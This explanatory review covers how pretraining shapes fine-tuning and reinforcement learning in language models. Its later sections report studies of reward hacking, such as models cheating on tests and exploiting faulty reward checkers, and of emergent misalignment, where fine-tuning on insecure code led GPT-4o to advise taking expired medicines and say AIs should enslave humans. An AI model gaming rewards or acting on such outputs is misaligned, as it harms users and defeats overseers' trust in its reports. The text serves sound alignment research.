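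The optimiser also affects the overlap. Malladi and colleagues show that early in fine-tuning, Adam behaves roughly like a method that uses only the sign of each slope, and they derive a separate kernel for it. In the example, training on the first behaviour with that method still lowers the second loss by 0.6 for each unit it lowers the first. Training on the second behaviour moves both parameters equally and lowers the first loss by about 0.71 for each unit it lowers the second. Under plain gradient descent, the figure was 0.6 in both directions.

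### Reweighting features or changing them

If the slopes g(x) stay nearly constant throughout training, so does the kernel. The fine-tuned model's output on any input is then the pretrained output plus a weighted sum of the kernel values between that input and each training example. With 32 examples there are 32 weights to find, however many parameters the network has. In this case, called the lazy or kernel regime, training only reweights features that the pretrained model already has. In the rich regime, also called feature learning, the slopes change during training, and so does the way one example affects another.

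A small network illustrates both. Its output is v1·w1·x1 + v2·w2·x2, so each feature is multiplied by two weights. Suppose pretraining leaves w1 at 1 and w2 at 0.1, and fine-tuning starts with v1 and v2 at 0. The only training example has both features equal to 1 and a target of 1, so the network could fit it using either feature alone. The first feature's contribution grows 100 times as fast as the second's, because the growth rates depend on the squares of w1 and w2. With very small steps, training ends with the first feature contributing about 99% of the output. A new input with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 therefore gets an output of about 0.01.

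Freezing w1 and w2 would give the same split, so reweighting alone explains the preference here. But if they are not frozen, w1 grows to about 1.27, and by the end of training the first feature responds to further training about 2.2 times as readily as at the start. In a longer series of tasks, that change would affect what the network learns next.

### Which of the two fine-tuning resembles

Malladi and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, with 16 or 64 examples per label. A predictor built only from the pretrained model's tangent kernel reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance on 12 of the tasks. On one set of film reviews, with 16 examples per label, it scored 88.3% and the fine-tuned model scored 89.0%.

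If a kernel predictor does well, the existing features are good enough for the task, but fine-tuning could still have solved it by changing them. So Malladi and colleagues also checked whether the slopes stayed roughly constant and whether a first-order estimate of the fine-tuned model recovered at least half of the improvement. Eight tasks consistently passed, though the researchers chose the thresholds by hand, and recovering half is a lenient standard.

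Kernel behaviour depended on phrasing the task as a blank to fill in, which resembles pretraining. When the task was to sort questions by type, the added prompt was only a colon, and with 16 examples per label the kernel predictor scored 56.0%, compared with 80.3% for fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the model has to adapt more when the prompt is poor. They also prove that very wide networks stay in the kernel regime if the pretrained model can already nearly solve the task. Some results remain unexplained, particularly on tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another.

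More recent evidence comes from the mistakes of fine-tuned models. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) works out what a model with fixed features would do with a ranking that has one exception. In one version, nine teams are ranked, and the data show each team beating the one ranked just below it, from team 1 down to team 9. The exception is a match in which team 6 beats team 4. The theory predicts correct answers for unseen pairs that are both above the exception or both below it, such as team 1 against team 3. For pairs on opposite sides, it predicts that the model may systematically choose the wrong winner, with team 3 against team 7 the hardest case.

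Fine-tuned Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters broadly matched these predictions. They did better than chance on pairs from the same side of the exception, but results on pairs across it varied, and some models were wrong more often than right. As the theory predicts, adding more well-ordered teams also hurt performance more than enlarging the contradictory loop. These particular errors support the theory more strongly than high scores would, because fewer theories predict them. However, the closest match came from training only the final layer of one model, with the features beneath it fixed, and the agreement was coarser for full fine-tuning.

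Cheng and Lippl also had models learn to rank poker hands, once in the true order and once in exactly the reverse order. The models generalised better from the true order. The two tasks have the same logical structure, so the difference most likely comes from what the models had learned about poker in pretraining.

### How few numbers fine-tuning needs

Another way to measure the influence of pretraining is to restrict fine-tuning severely and see how much still works. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020), training adjusts only d numbers. A fixed random projection turns these into changes to all the weights:

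new weights = pretrained weights + projection of the d numbers

The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of dimensions, d, in which fine-tuning can reach 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of answers right, fine-tuning restricted to d dimensions has to get at least 76.5% right.

RoBERTa-Large has hundreds of millions of parameters, but training just 207 numbers was enough for it to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. Judging whether two questions mean the same thing took 774. BERT-Base, a smaller and older model, needed 1,608 and 8,030 for the same two tasks. These figures come from a version of the method that also learns how strongly to change each layer. Without that, RoBERTa-Large needed 322 numbers for the paraphrase task. All of these figures are upper bounds, because the directions were chosen at random and better ones could require fewer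 numbers.

Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 updates, up to 200,000. It fell steadily, although pretraining never included those tasks. Harder tasks had higher intrinsic dimensions throughout. Intrinsic dimension also tended to be lower in larger models, but this is weaker evidence because the models differed in their pretraining too. The researchers used existing models because training one design at many sizes would have taken too much compute.

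A random set of 207 directions has no special connection to paraphrases, yet it contains a usable solution. This suggests that such solutions are plentiful near the pretrained weights. It doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning stays within so few directions, or that the last 10% of performance is as easy to reach.

LoRA adapters put a similar restriction to practical use. For each chosen weight matrix W, training leaves W as it is and adds a product of two thin matrices:

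new W = W + scale × B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the adapter has rank 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W. B starts at zero, so the model is initially identical to the pretrained model.

*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) compares rank-8 adapters with full fine-tuning. The table gives both methods' average scores over three seeds, in percent, with Adam as the optimiser.

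| Model and task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, five language-understanding tasks | 89.14 | 88.93 |
| Llama 2-7B, commonsense questions | 67.52 | 67.37 |
| Llama 2-7B, mathematics | 61.66 | 59.64 |
| Llama 2-7B, writing code | 35.57 | 27.85 |

The restriction has almost no effect on the scores in the first two rows, but it lowers the code score by nearly eight points, so a small adapter of this kind can't capture everything that fine-tuning can teach. Malladi and colleagues prove that if ordinary gradient descent stays in the kernel regime, LoRA with a high enough rank has nearly the same kernel and should therefore generalise in nearly the same way. The proof doesn't cover cases where the features change during training.

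### How pretraining sets the bias of fine-tuning

Pretraining doesn't automatically make a network favour its old features. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analysed networks like the v and w example, but with many features. They pretrained the network on one task, reset its second layer, and then trained the network on another task. When many solutions fit the second task, training ends at the one with the lowest total penalty. In the table, β is a feature's weight after fine-tuning, b is its weight after pretraining, and the rows are extreme cases.

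| What fine-tuning favours | Penalty, summed over features | Conditions that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Features that pretraining made strong | β² / size of b | Small starting weights, first layer much larger than the second |
| A few features, old or new | size of β | First layer much smaller than the second, second layer reset near zero |
| Many small contributions, old or new | β² | Large starting weights, or second layer reset to large values |

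In the last two cases, the penalty doesn't depend on what the network learned in pretraining. Real networks can lie in between, with some bias toward old features and some toward using few of them. But Anguita and colleagues prove that a network can't have both biases at full strength.

The theory also implies that two pretrained networks can compute the same function and still learn differently afterwards. Suppose two networks with identical outputs both give a feature a total weight of 1, which is the product of its weights in the first and second layers. Those weights are 1 and 1 in the first network, and 0.1 and 10 in the second. If we reset both second-layer weights to zero and resume training, the feature's total weight starts growing 100 times as fast in the first network as in the second. Testing a pretrained model's behaviour therefore can't fully reveal how fine-tuning will change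 it.

Anguita and colleagues tested the theory on an image network. They pretrained it on 98 of 100 classes of photographs and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for 50 random splits. Starting the early layers with smaller weights improved results on new photographs, and making all the starting weights larger worsened them. After fine-tuning, the final layer's internal activity had fewer dimensions but stayed aligned with the pretrained activity, which fits the in-between case. Because the task stayed the same while the starting weights varied, the results are fairly direct evidence that those weights affect the bias. However, the order of the results was not always consistent, and the transformers in the study were trained only on modular arithmetic.

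The pretraining optimiser also matters. Dragutinović and colleagues found that gradient descent and Muon can leave a network relying on different features. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) pretrained GPT-2-small once with AdamW and once with Muon, then fine-tuned both versions on mathematics, code and instruction following at many step sizes. For each run they measured how well the model learned the new task and how much worse it became at predicting its pretraining text. Using the same optimiser in both stages gave the best trade-off between the two every time. AdamW also did best for fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, which its developers had pretrained with AdamW, but the team had no suitable Muon-trained model of that size to compare.

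To explain this, Liu and colleagues estimate forgetting in a layer from its change in weights, ΔW, and the activity x that pretraining text produces in the layer's inputs:

forgetting ≈ ½ × average of (size of ΔW·x)²

If one input usually has an activity of 1 and another 0.1, changing a weight on the first by one unit disrupts what the model has already learned by 0.5, and the same change on the second disrupts it by 0.005. Changes in some directions are therefore much less disruptive than in others. AdamW produced sparser activity than Muon, with fewer inputs strongly active at a time. Under simplifying assumptions, Liu and colleagues prove that the activity pattern produced by one family of optimisers is best suited to further updates from that family.

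Qu and colleagues found the same effect in two models with 561 million parameters, one pretrained with Muon and the other with Adam. Each model predicted new text slightly worse after fine-tuning with a different optimiser than after fine-tuning with its original one. LoRA reduced this disadvantage by 39% for the Muon-trained model and 78% for the Adam-trained one. Qu and colleagues attribute the reduction to LoRA's limit on how far the weights can change.

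LoRA's low-rank updates seem to help protect old knowledge mainly when the updates would otherwise be too large or fit the pretrained model badly. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA "learns less and forgets less" than full fine-tuning, and Liu and colleagues reproduced that result when they gave each method only the step size that was best for learning. When they tried a range of step sizes, however, they could always find a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 that learned at least as much as a given LoRA model and forgot less. Full fine-tuning with the original optimiser also beat LoRA in the text-prediction experiment of Qu and colleagues.

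A better pretrained model doesn't always stay better after fine-tuning. The Muon version of GPT-2 predicted the mathematics data better than the AdamW version before fine-tuning, but the AdamW version had a slightly better trade-off after each was fine-tuned on those data with its own optimiser. Liu and colleagues suspect that Muon's tendency to memorise hurts performance when fine-tuning data are scarce. In a separate test, Muon memorised more shuffled text than AdamW but slightly less normal text.

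### When the first-order picture fails

The tangent kernel describes one small step from the current weights. Over a longer distance, the slopes themselves change. In the example of formal writing and cautious advice, suppose the second loss has a curvature of 0.4 along the path. After the parameters have moved a distance s, it has changed by

−0.6 × s + 0.2 × s²

After one unit, the second loss has fallen by 0.4 instead of 0.6. After three units the benefit is gone, and after that the second behaviour is worse than when training began. An overlap measured at the start of fine-tuning can therefore have the wrong sign by the end.

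Step size can determine whether fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime. In experiments by Malladi and colleagues, the kernel predictor sorted news articles by topic well, yet fine-tuning with Adam did not behave like a kernel method. They think it would have done so with a very small step size, but a larger one gave the best results.

Developers can force the first-order picture to hold for longer by penalising distance from the pretrained weights. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, prove an upper limit on how far training can move the weights, assuming squared error. Without a penalty, the limit grows in proportion to the training time t. With a penalty of strength λ, it grows in proportion to

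(1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

If λ is 0.1, this bound levels off at 10, while without a penalty it reaches 100 after 100 units of time. But even with the penalty, the bound on the gap between the real model and its first-order estimate keeps growing with time. A very strong penalty can also stop the model from learning the new task well.

Gradient training can eventually change the core. Intrinsic dimension fell steadily during pretraining through ordinary updates, so enough of them do change which tasks a model can easily learn. Fine-tuning with large steps, or on a very large amount of data, could do the same. Marks and colleagues observed that features usually survive fine-tuning, which suggests that this is not the normal outcome. But the experiments on language models described here used supervised training, mostly on small datasets or for a few passes through the data, and models of at most 7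 billion parameters. They don't show how far the features move during long runs of reinforcement learning.

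## How sampling limits what reinforcement learning can reinforce

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, so what the model learned in pretraining affects both how easily a behaviour changes and whether it ever appears in an output that can be rewarded.

### One update, step by step

Reinforcement learning on language models usually uses policy-gradient methods. In each training step, the model samples several outputs for a prompt, and a checker scores each one, for example giving 1 to a maths solution with the right final answer and 0 to any other. The update then makes the outputs that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.

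Let π(y) be the probability that the model produces output y, and r(y) the reward for it. Training tries to raise the average reward J, which is the sum of π(y) × r(y) over all possible outputs. There are far too many outputs to compute the slopes of this sum directly. But the slope of π(y) equals π(y) times the slope of log π(y), so the gradient of J is the average of r(y) times the slopes of log π(y), taken over outputs drawn from the model. A few samples are enough to estimate that average:

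change in parameters = step size × average of A(y) × slopes of log π(y)

The advantage, A(y), measures how much better an output did than the others. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular method, calculates it by subtracting the average reward for the prompt from the output's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight sampled solutions are right, each right one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

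Suppose two behaviours would earn the same reward, but the model shows one in 10% of its outputs and the other in 0.1%. In eight samples, the first has a 57% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.9^8), and the second has a 0.8% chance (1 − 0.999^8). The second would need about 840 samples to reach 57%. A behaviour that can occur on many prompts has more chances to appear. In a batch of 100 prompts with eight samples each, the rarer one has a 55% chance of appearing at least once.

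Training can't directly strengthen a behaviour that never appears in the samples. The behaviour may still become more likely, because making bad outputs less likely leaves more probability for all the others, and because outputs share parameters, so strengthening one can strengthen similar ones. Neither effect depends on whether the behaviour would have earned any reward.

The same limit applies to unwanted behaviour. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward checkers, notes that a model cannot exploit a checker's mistake if it is too weak to produce the output that triggers the mistake. Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

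### Why the commoner behaviour pulls ahead

A softmax policy gives each behaviour i an adjustable score z_i and makes its probability proportional to e^(z_i). One gradient step on the average reward changes the scores by

change in z_i = step size × π_i × (r_i − J)

The factor π_i is there because the model has to sample a behaviour before a reward can affect it. If behaviours a and b both earn a reward of 1, the log of their ratio is z_a − z_b, so

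change in log(π_a / π_b) = step size × (π_a − π_b) × (1 − J)

This is positive as long as a is more common than b and some outputs still fail. The more common behaviour therefore extends its lead, even though both earn the same reward.

The table shows how the earlier example changes during training with very small steps, with all other outputs grouped as a third option that gets no reward.

| Stage of training | Commoner behaviour | Rarer behaviour | Unrewarded outputs | Ratio of the two behaviours |
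|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 100 |
| Half of outputs earn reward | 49.8% | 0.17% | 50% | About 300 |
| 99% of outputs earn reward | 98.97% | 0.03% | 1% | About 2,900 |

At first the rarer behaviour becomes more common as the unrewarded outputs decline, but it ends up less common than it started, even though it earned full reward every time it appeared. If two behaviours start out equally common, one will usually be sampled more often by chance. Training then enlarges its lead according to the same formula, so which behaviour ends up more common can depend on the random seed.

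How fast the gap grows depends on the update rule. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses an idealised rule that multiplies each option's probability by an exponential of its estimated advantage. If those estimates were exact, two equally rewarded behaviours would keep their ratio of 100 to 1, so the rarer one would not catch up under this rule either.

A KL penalty also preserves the ratio. The KL divergence from a reference model is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over outputs from the model in training, where π_ref is the reference model's probability. With a penalty of strength β, training maximises

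average reward − β × KL divergence

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve this total. That requires r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) to be the same for every output, which gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two behaviours, Z cancels:

π_a / π_b = (π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)) × e^((r_a − r_b)/β)

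If the two behaviours earn equal rewards, the ratio stays at 100 to 1 for any β. The rarer behaviour needs an extra reward of β × log 100, or about 4.6β, to become as likely as the other. If β is 0.1, that is 0.46, nearly half the reward for a correct answer.

The KL penalty keeps the rarer behaviour from disappearing. With β at 0.1 and equal rewards, it makes up 0.99% of outputs at the optimum, ten times its starting share. Training would reach that optimum if it estimated everything perfectly, but a run that rarely samples the behaviour may stop well short of it. Several of the experiments described below used no KL penalty.

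### Rewards that carry no information

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already does, even a meaningless reward might have an effect. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several substitutes for the usual reward. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Before training, it solved 49.4% of them.

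| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from the uninformative rewards, and some got worse. The rewards and the procedure were the same, so the difference must come from the starting models.

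Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to what they call code reasoning. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, which it could not run. It got 60.9% of those answers right, and at most 35% of the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers containing code to 95.6%. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, but the same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

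Code is only part of the explanation. The gain from rewarding well-formatted answers disappeared when those answers also had to contain no Python. But rewarding wrong answers only if they contained no Python still raised MATH-500 scores as much as rewarding any wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, a related general-purpose model that did worse with code, most of the improvement came from no longer writing code.

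It is harder to explain how random rewards can strengthen a behaviour, because GRPO subtracts the average reward from each output's reward to get its advantage, so random rewards push each output up as often as down. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one round of updates can move the probability of a token (a word or part of one). Once the probability has risen 20% above its old value, positive advantages stop counting but negative ones still do, so random rewards push it back down on average. The reverse happens once it has fallen 20% below.

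The asymmetry arises for tokens that are already likely. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push the token's probability up. A token at 0.5 can reach both its limits, 0.4 and 0.6. Over many updates, clipping could therefore favour what the model was already likely to write.

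Experiments disagree on whether random rewards can improve accuracy without clipping. Shao and colleagues found no reliable gain when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with clipping switched off, although single runs rose or fell by chance. Chen and colleagues trained the same model on random rewards and found that accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction. Their runs without clipping are stronger evidence against clipping as the explanation for the gains than this calculation is, because random updates largely cancel out over many steps while a small effect in a constant direction adds up.

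Wu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the gains, that the model had already seen the test problems. When they showed it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Both models scored zero on the same test with LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems. Wu and colleagues then trained on newly generated arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards, which graded answers by how close they were to the right one, steadily improved performance. Random rewards brought little or no improvement, and rewarding wrong answers over right ones quickly ruined performance.

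This is strong evidence that MATH-500 is a poor test for Qwen models, but weaker evidence that memorised answers caused the whole gain, because long arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new to the models. Chen and colleagues found that a smaller Qwen-Math model gained less, though it had probably been trained on the problems too. A Llama model trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps before its training became unstable. But both its base model and DeepSeek-R1 also showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500, so its gain doesn't rule out memorisation.

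Chen and colleagues think the model's strength matters most. They calculate how much of the reinforcement due to correct answers is lost when rewards are random. If n of 16 sampled answers are correct, the average loss is n(16 − n)/16, which is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The smaller loss when most answers are correct fits their observation that strong models train more smoothly on random rewards. The calculation doesn't explain why accuracy rises, because random rewards give correct answers no reinforcement on average, however many there are.

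*Checking the Checkers* calls the question open, since the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Some of the gain may not have required training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team that ran the original experiment, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that a gain from training should at least exceed what better prompting achieves before anyone calls it better reasoning. The model already had the means to score higher before training, whether it drew on code, memory or a response to formatting.

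### Whether training adds abilities

Reinforcement learning with a correct reward could in principle teach a model to solve new problems, rather than only make its existing solutions more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

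Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, and the trained model would solve only one.

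Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

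More attempts also give a model more chances to guess the answer, so the team read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it answered correctly, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. The samples are small, but lucky guesses can't explain most of the base model's successes on these problems.

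The narrowing resembles the softmax example, in which the rarer behaviour became less likely even though it was just as good. The comparison is loose because pass@k covers many problems, and a habit that helps on most of them may displace a different one that a few of them need.

The sampling limit also changes during training. Suppose a solution needs two skills that the model shows independently, each in 1% of attempts. The model combines them in one attempt in 10,000, so rewarding only complete solutions would hardly ever strengthen either skill. If training first rewards each skill separately on easier problems and raises both to 50%, the model combines them in a quarter of attempts. Training can therefore reach a solution that the base model almost never produces, while reinforcing only what the model samples at each stage.

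Curriculum training, which arranges problems so that earlier ones prepare the model for later ones, could exploit this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Longer training could have the same effect if rewards for partial skills keep bringing new combinations of skills within reach. But more steps alone don't guarantee this, since Yue and colleagues found that as training went on, accuracy on one attempt rose while the share of problems solved in 256 attempts fell.

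The experiments of Wu and colleagues provide some evidence of progress beyond the base model. On their new arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Sixteen attempts is a weak test, though, since the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments sometimes needed hundreds to match the trained ones. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods of the time and expect that larger runs, better exploration and tasks with many rounds of interaction might do more.

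### Why training on its own outputs keeps a model close to where it started

Sampling also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on maths, science questions and tool use, using a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They used GRPO without a KL penalty, ran dozens of versions of each method, and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. With reinforcement learning, old abilities stayed almost unchanged as the new one improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task, but the models lost much more of their old abilities.

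They found that the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. In the language models, this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting poorly in their tests, so "close to the original" here means having similar output probabilities.

A smaller experiment isolates the cause better. The researchers pretrained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, which made many ways of answering equally good. Supervised training on an arbitrary one of these caused more forgetting on the clothing pictures than reinforcement learning did. But when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers,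 supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore came from which solution the network learned, and reinforcement learning happened to find one close to the network's existing answers.

Unlike supervised training, GRPO trains a model on its own outputs, and on failures as well as successes. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues tested four methods on the science questions. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while one that used outside examples of both right and wrong answers behaved like ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The difference in behaviour therefore came from training on-policy, meaning on outputs from the current model.

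A reward of 1 or 0 makes the reason easy to see. Discarding the outputs that fail and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1 gives a new distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that always succeed, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original. In the example of the two behaviours, it gives the more common one a probability of 99% and the rarer one 1%, with a divergence of 2.29. A model trained on outside examples of only the rarer behaviour would earn the same reward, but its divergence would be 6.91.

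They also prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the closest fully successful policy. The softmax example differs slightly because plain gradient steps drive the rarer behaviour's probability towards zero. Always choosing the more common behaviour has a divergence of 2.30, barely above the minimum. A model can therefore stay very close to its starting point by this measure and still lose its rare behaviours. This may explain how a model trained with reinforcement learning can forget little yet solve a narrower range of problems.

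Shenfeld and colleagues have no detailed explanation of why a larger divergence on one task damages others. They also note that nobody knows whether the relationship holds in the largest models, and that they did not test methods that learn from the outputs of earlier versions of the model.

### Whether reward becomes the model's goal

In a policy-gradient update, the reward only sets the size and direction of the change. The update strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded output, and the model need never observe or represent the reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that it does not follow from how training works that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward, although people often describe it that way.

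Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, an agent rewarded for each recorded parcel delivery would qualify if it reliably preferred recording a false delivery to making a real one that went unrecorded. The CoinRun agents were not reward optimisers in this sense, since they ran past the coin that would have rewarded them. But they were simple agents that could not reason about their training, so their behaviour is weak evidence about what a more capable model would learn.

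One objection is that the argument applies only to some algorithms. Turner later specified that it covers model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the agent doesn't use a model of the world to predict the results of its actions. Some other systems choose actions by predicting how much reward each will bring, so reward is directly their target. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* credits the writer gwern with the view that this is true of a broad range of algorithms. Critics add that people and capable AI systems plan ahead, so an argument about model-free learning may miss the most important cases.

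Another objection is that some language models cheat on tests to earn reward. This reward hacking fits both the critics' view and Turner's account. A model might cheat because it is pursuing a high score, or because it once sampled a shortcut and training strengthened it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to test the model in a situation where the familiar shortcut no longer earns reward and the model has to find another way to get it.

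Reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's reasoning about how its outputs are scored only if the model sometimes produces such reasoning during training. When it does, and the reasoning helps it score well, the update will reinforce that reasoning as it would any other useful step.

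## Why narrow harmful training produces broad misalignment

Supervised fine-tuning can strengthen behaviours that a model has never sampled, and even behaviours that appear in none of the training examples. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which harmful examples from one narrow domain make a model behave badly in many others.

### The insecure-code experiment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original finding, first reported in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests that did not mention security, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. But it also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code. It told a bored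 user to look for expired medicines that might cause wooziness, and wrote that AIs should enslave humans.

The team measured the effect by asking the model eight open-ended questions many times. A second model gave each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for how well it fitted human values and one for coherence. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and much lower for weaker models such as GPT-3.5.

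These rates depend heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original team chose the eight questions because they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate for GPT-4o was 6%.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that experts surveyed before publication found it highly unexpected that narrow harmful training produces broad misalignment. Their surprise shows that researchers could not reliably predict what fine-tuning would change.

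### What the comparison models showed

Betley and colleagues trained several comparison models to find out which part of the data mattered. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code is not enough to cause the effect. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not show the same broad misbehaviour either, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests.

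The most informative comparison kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code, for example to use in teaching. Training on this data did not produce similar misalignment. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the intent behind the answers matters more than their content. Putting a security flaw in someone's program implies malice or indifference unless they asked for it.

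Fine-tuning on data other than code can also produce broad misalignment. In another experiment, researchers instructed GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences, which produced many numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They then fine-tuned a model on the sequences with the instruction removed. This model also gave misaligned answers, most often when the questions had the same format as the training data. Models trained on numbers generated without the instruction gave almost no misaligned answers.

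The effect does not depend on safety training. Betley and colleagues tested whether it arises because safety training teaches a model a sharp distinction between good and bad behaviour, which fine-tuning then reverses. They fine-tuned a Qwen model that had only been through pretraining. The fine-tuned model answered everything with code, so they placed each question inside a small web program. After training on insecure code, it often gave misaligned answers, more often than the safety-trained version did in the same format. It gave far fewer after training on secure code.

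The exact rates are uncertain because some answers were both insecure code and misaligned, such as a program that displays "join my cult". But *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) also found the effect in models without safety training and in reasoning models after reinforcement learning.

### Training a model to misbehave only in medicine

These experiments do not show whether a model could have learned only the narrow behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found a way to train such a model. They trained it on bad medical advice, which produces more coherent misaligned answers than insecure code does. GPT-4o wrote both the patients' questions and the subtly wrong replies. The table gives the percentages the team first reported in 2025.

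| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of bad medical advice | About 60% | About 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1 to 12 with good advice in other domains | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with a KL penalty in other domains | Up to 65% | 0% |

The obvious method, mixing in good advice from other domains, did not confine the bad behaviour to medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, even though the other five sixths contradicted a policy of giving bad advice everywhere. With less bad advice, it learned neither the broad behaviour nor the narrow one effectively. Similarly, the maze agents kept following a proxy goal even though some training levels contradicted it.

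The team succeeded by penalising changes outside medicine directly. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a parallel one in another domain such as finance, with a good and a bad answer. Training then minimised

loss = cross-entropy on bad medical advice + β × KL divergence from the original model in other domains

Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to each word of the training answer, and β is the strength of the penalty. With a small β, the model appeared to have learned only the narrow behaviour, but multiplying its weight changes by a constant brought the broad misalignment back. The model had learned the general solution, but too weakly for it to show. With a larger β, scaling up the changes no longer had this effect, so the team used the models trained with a larger β for its comparisons.

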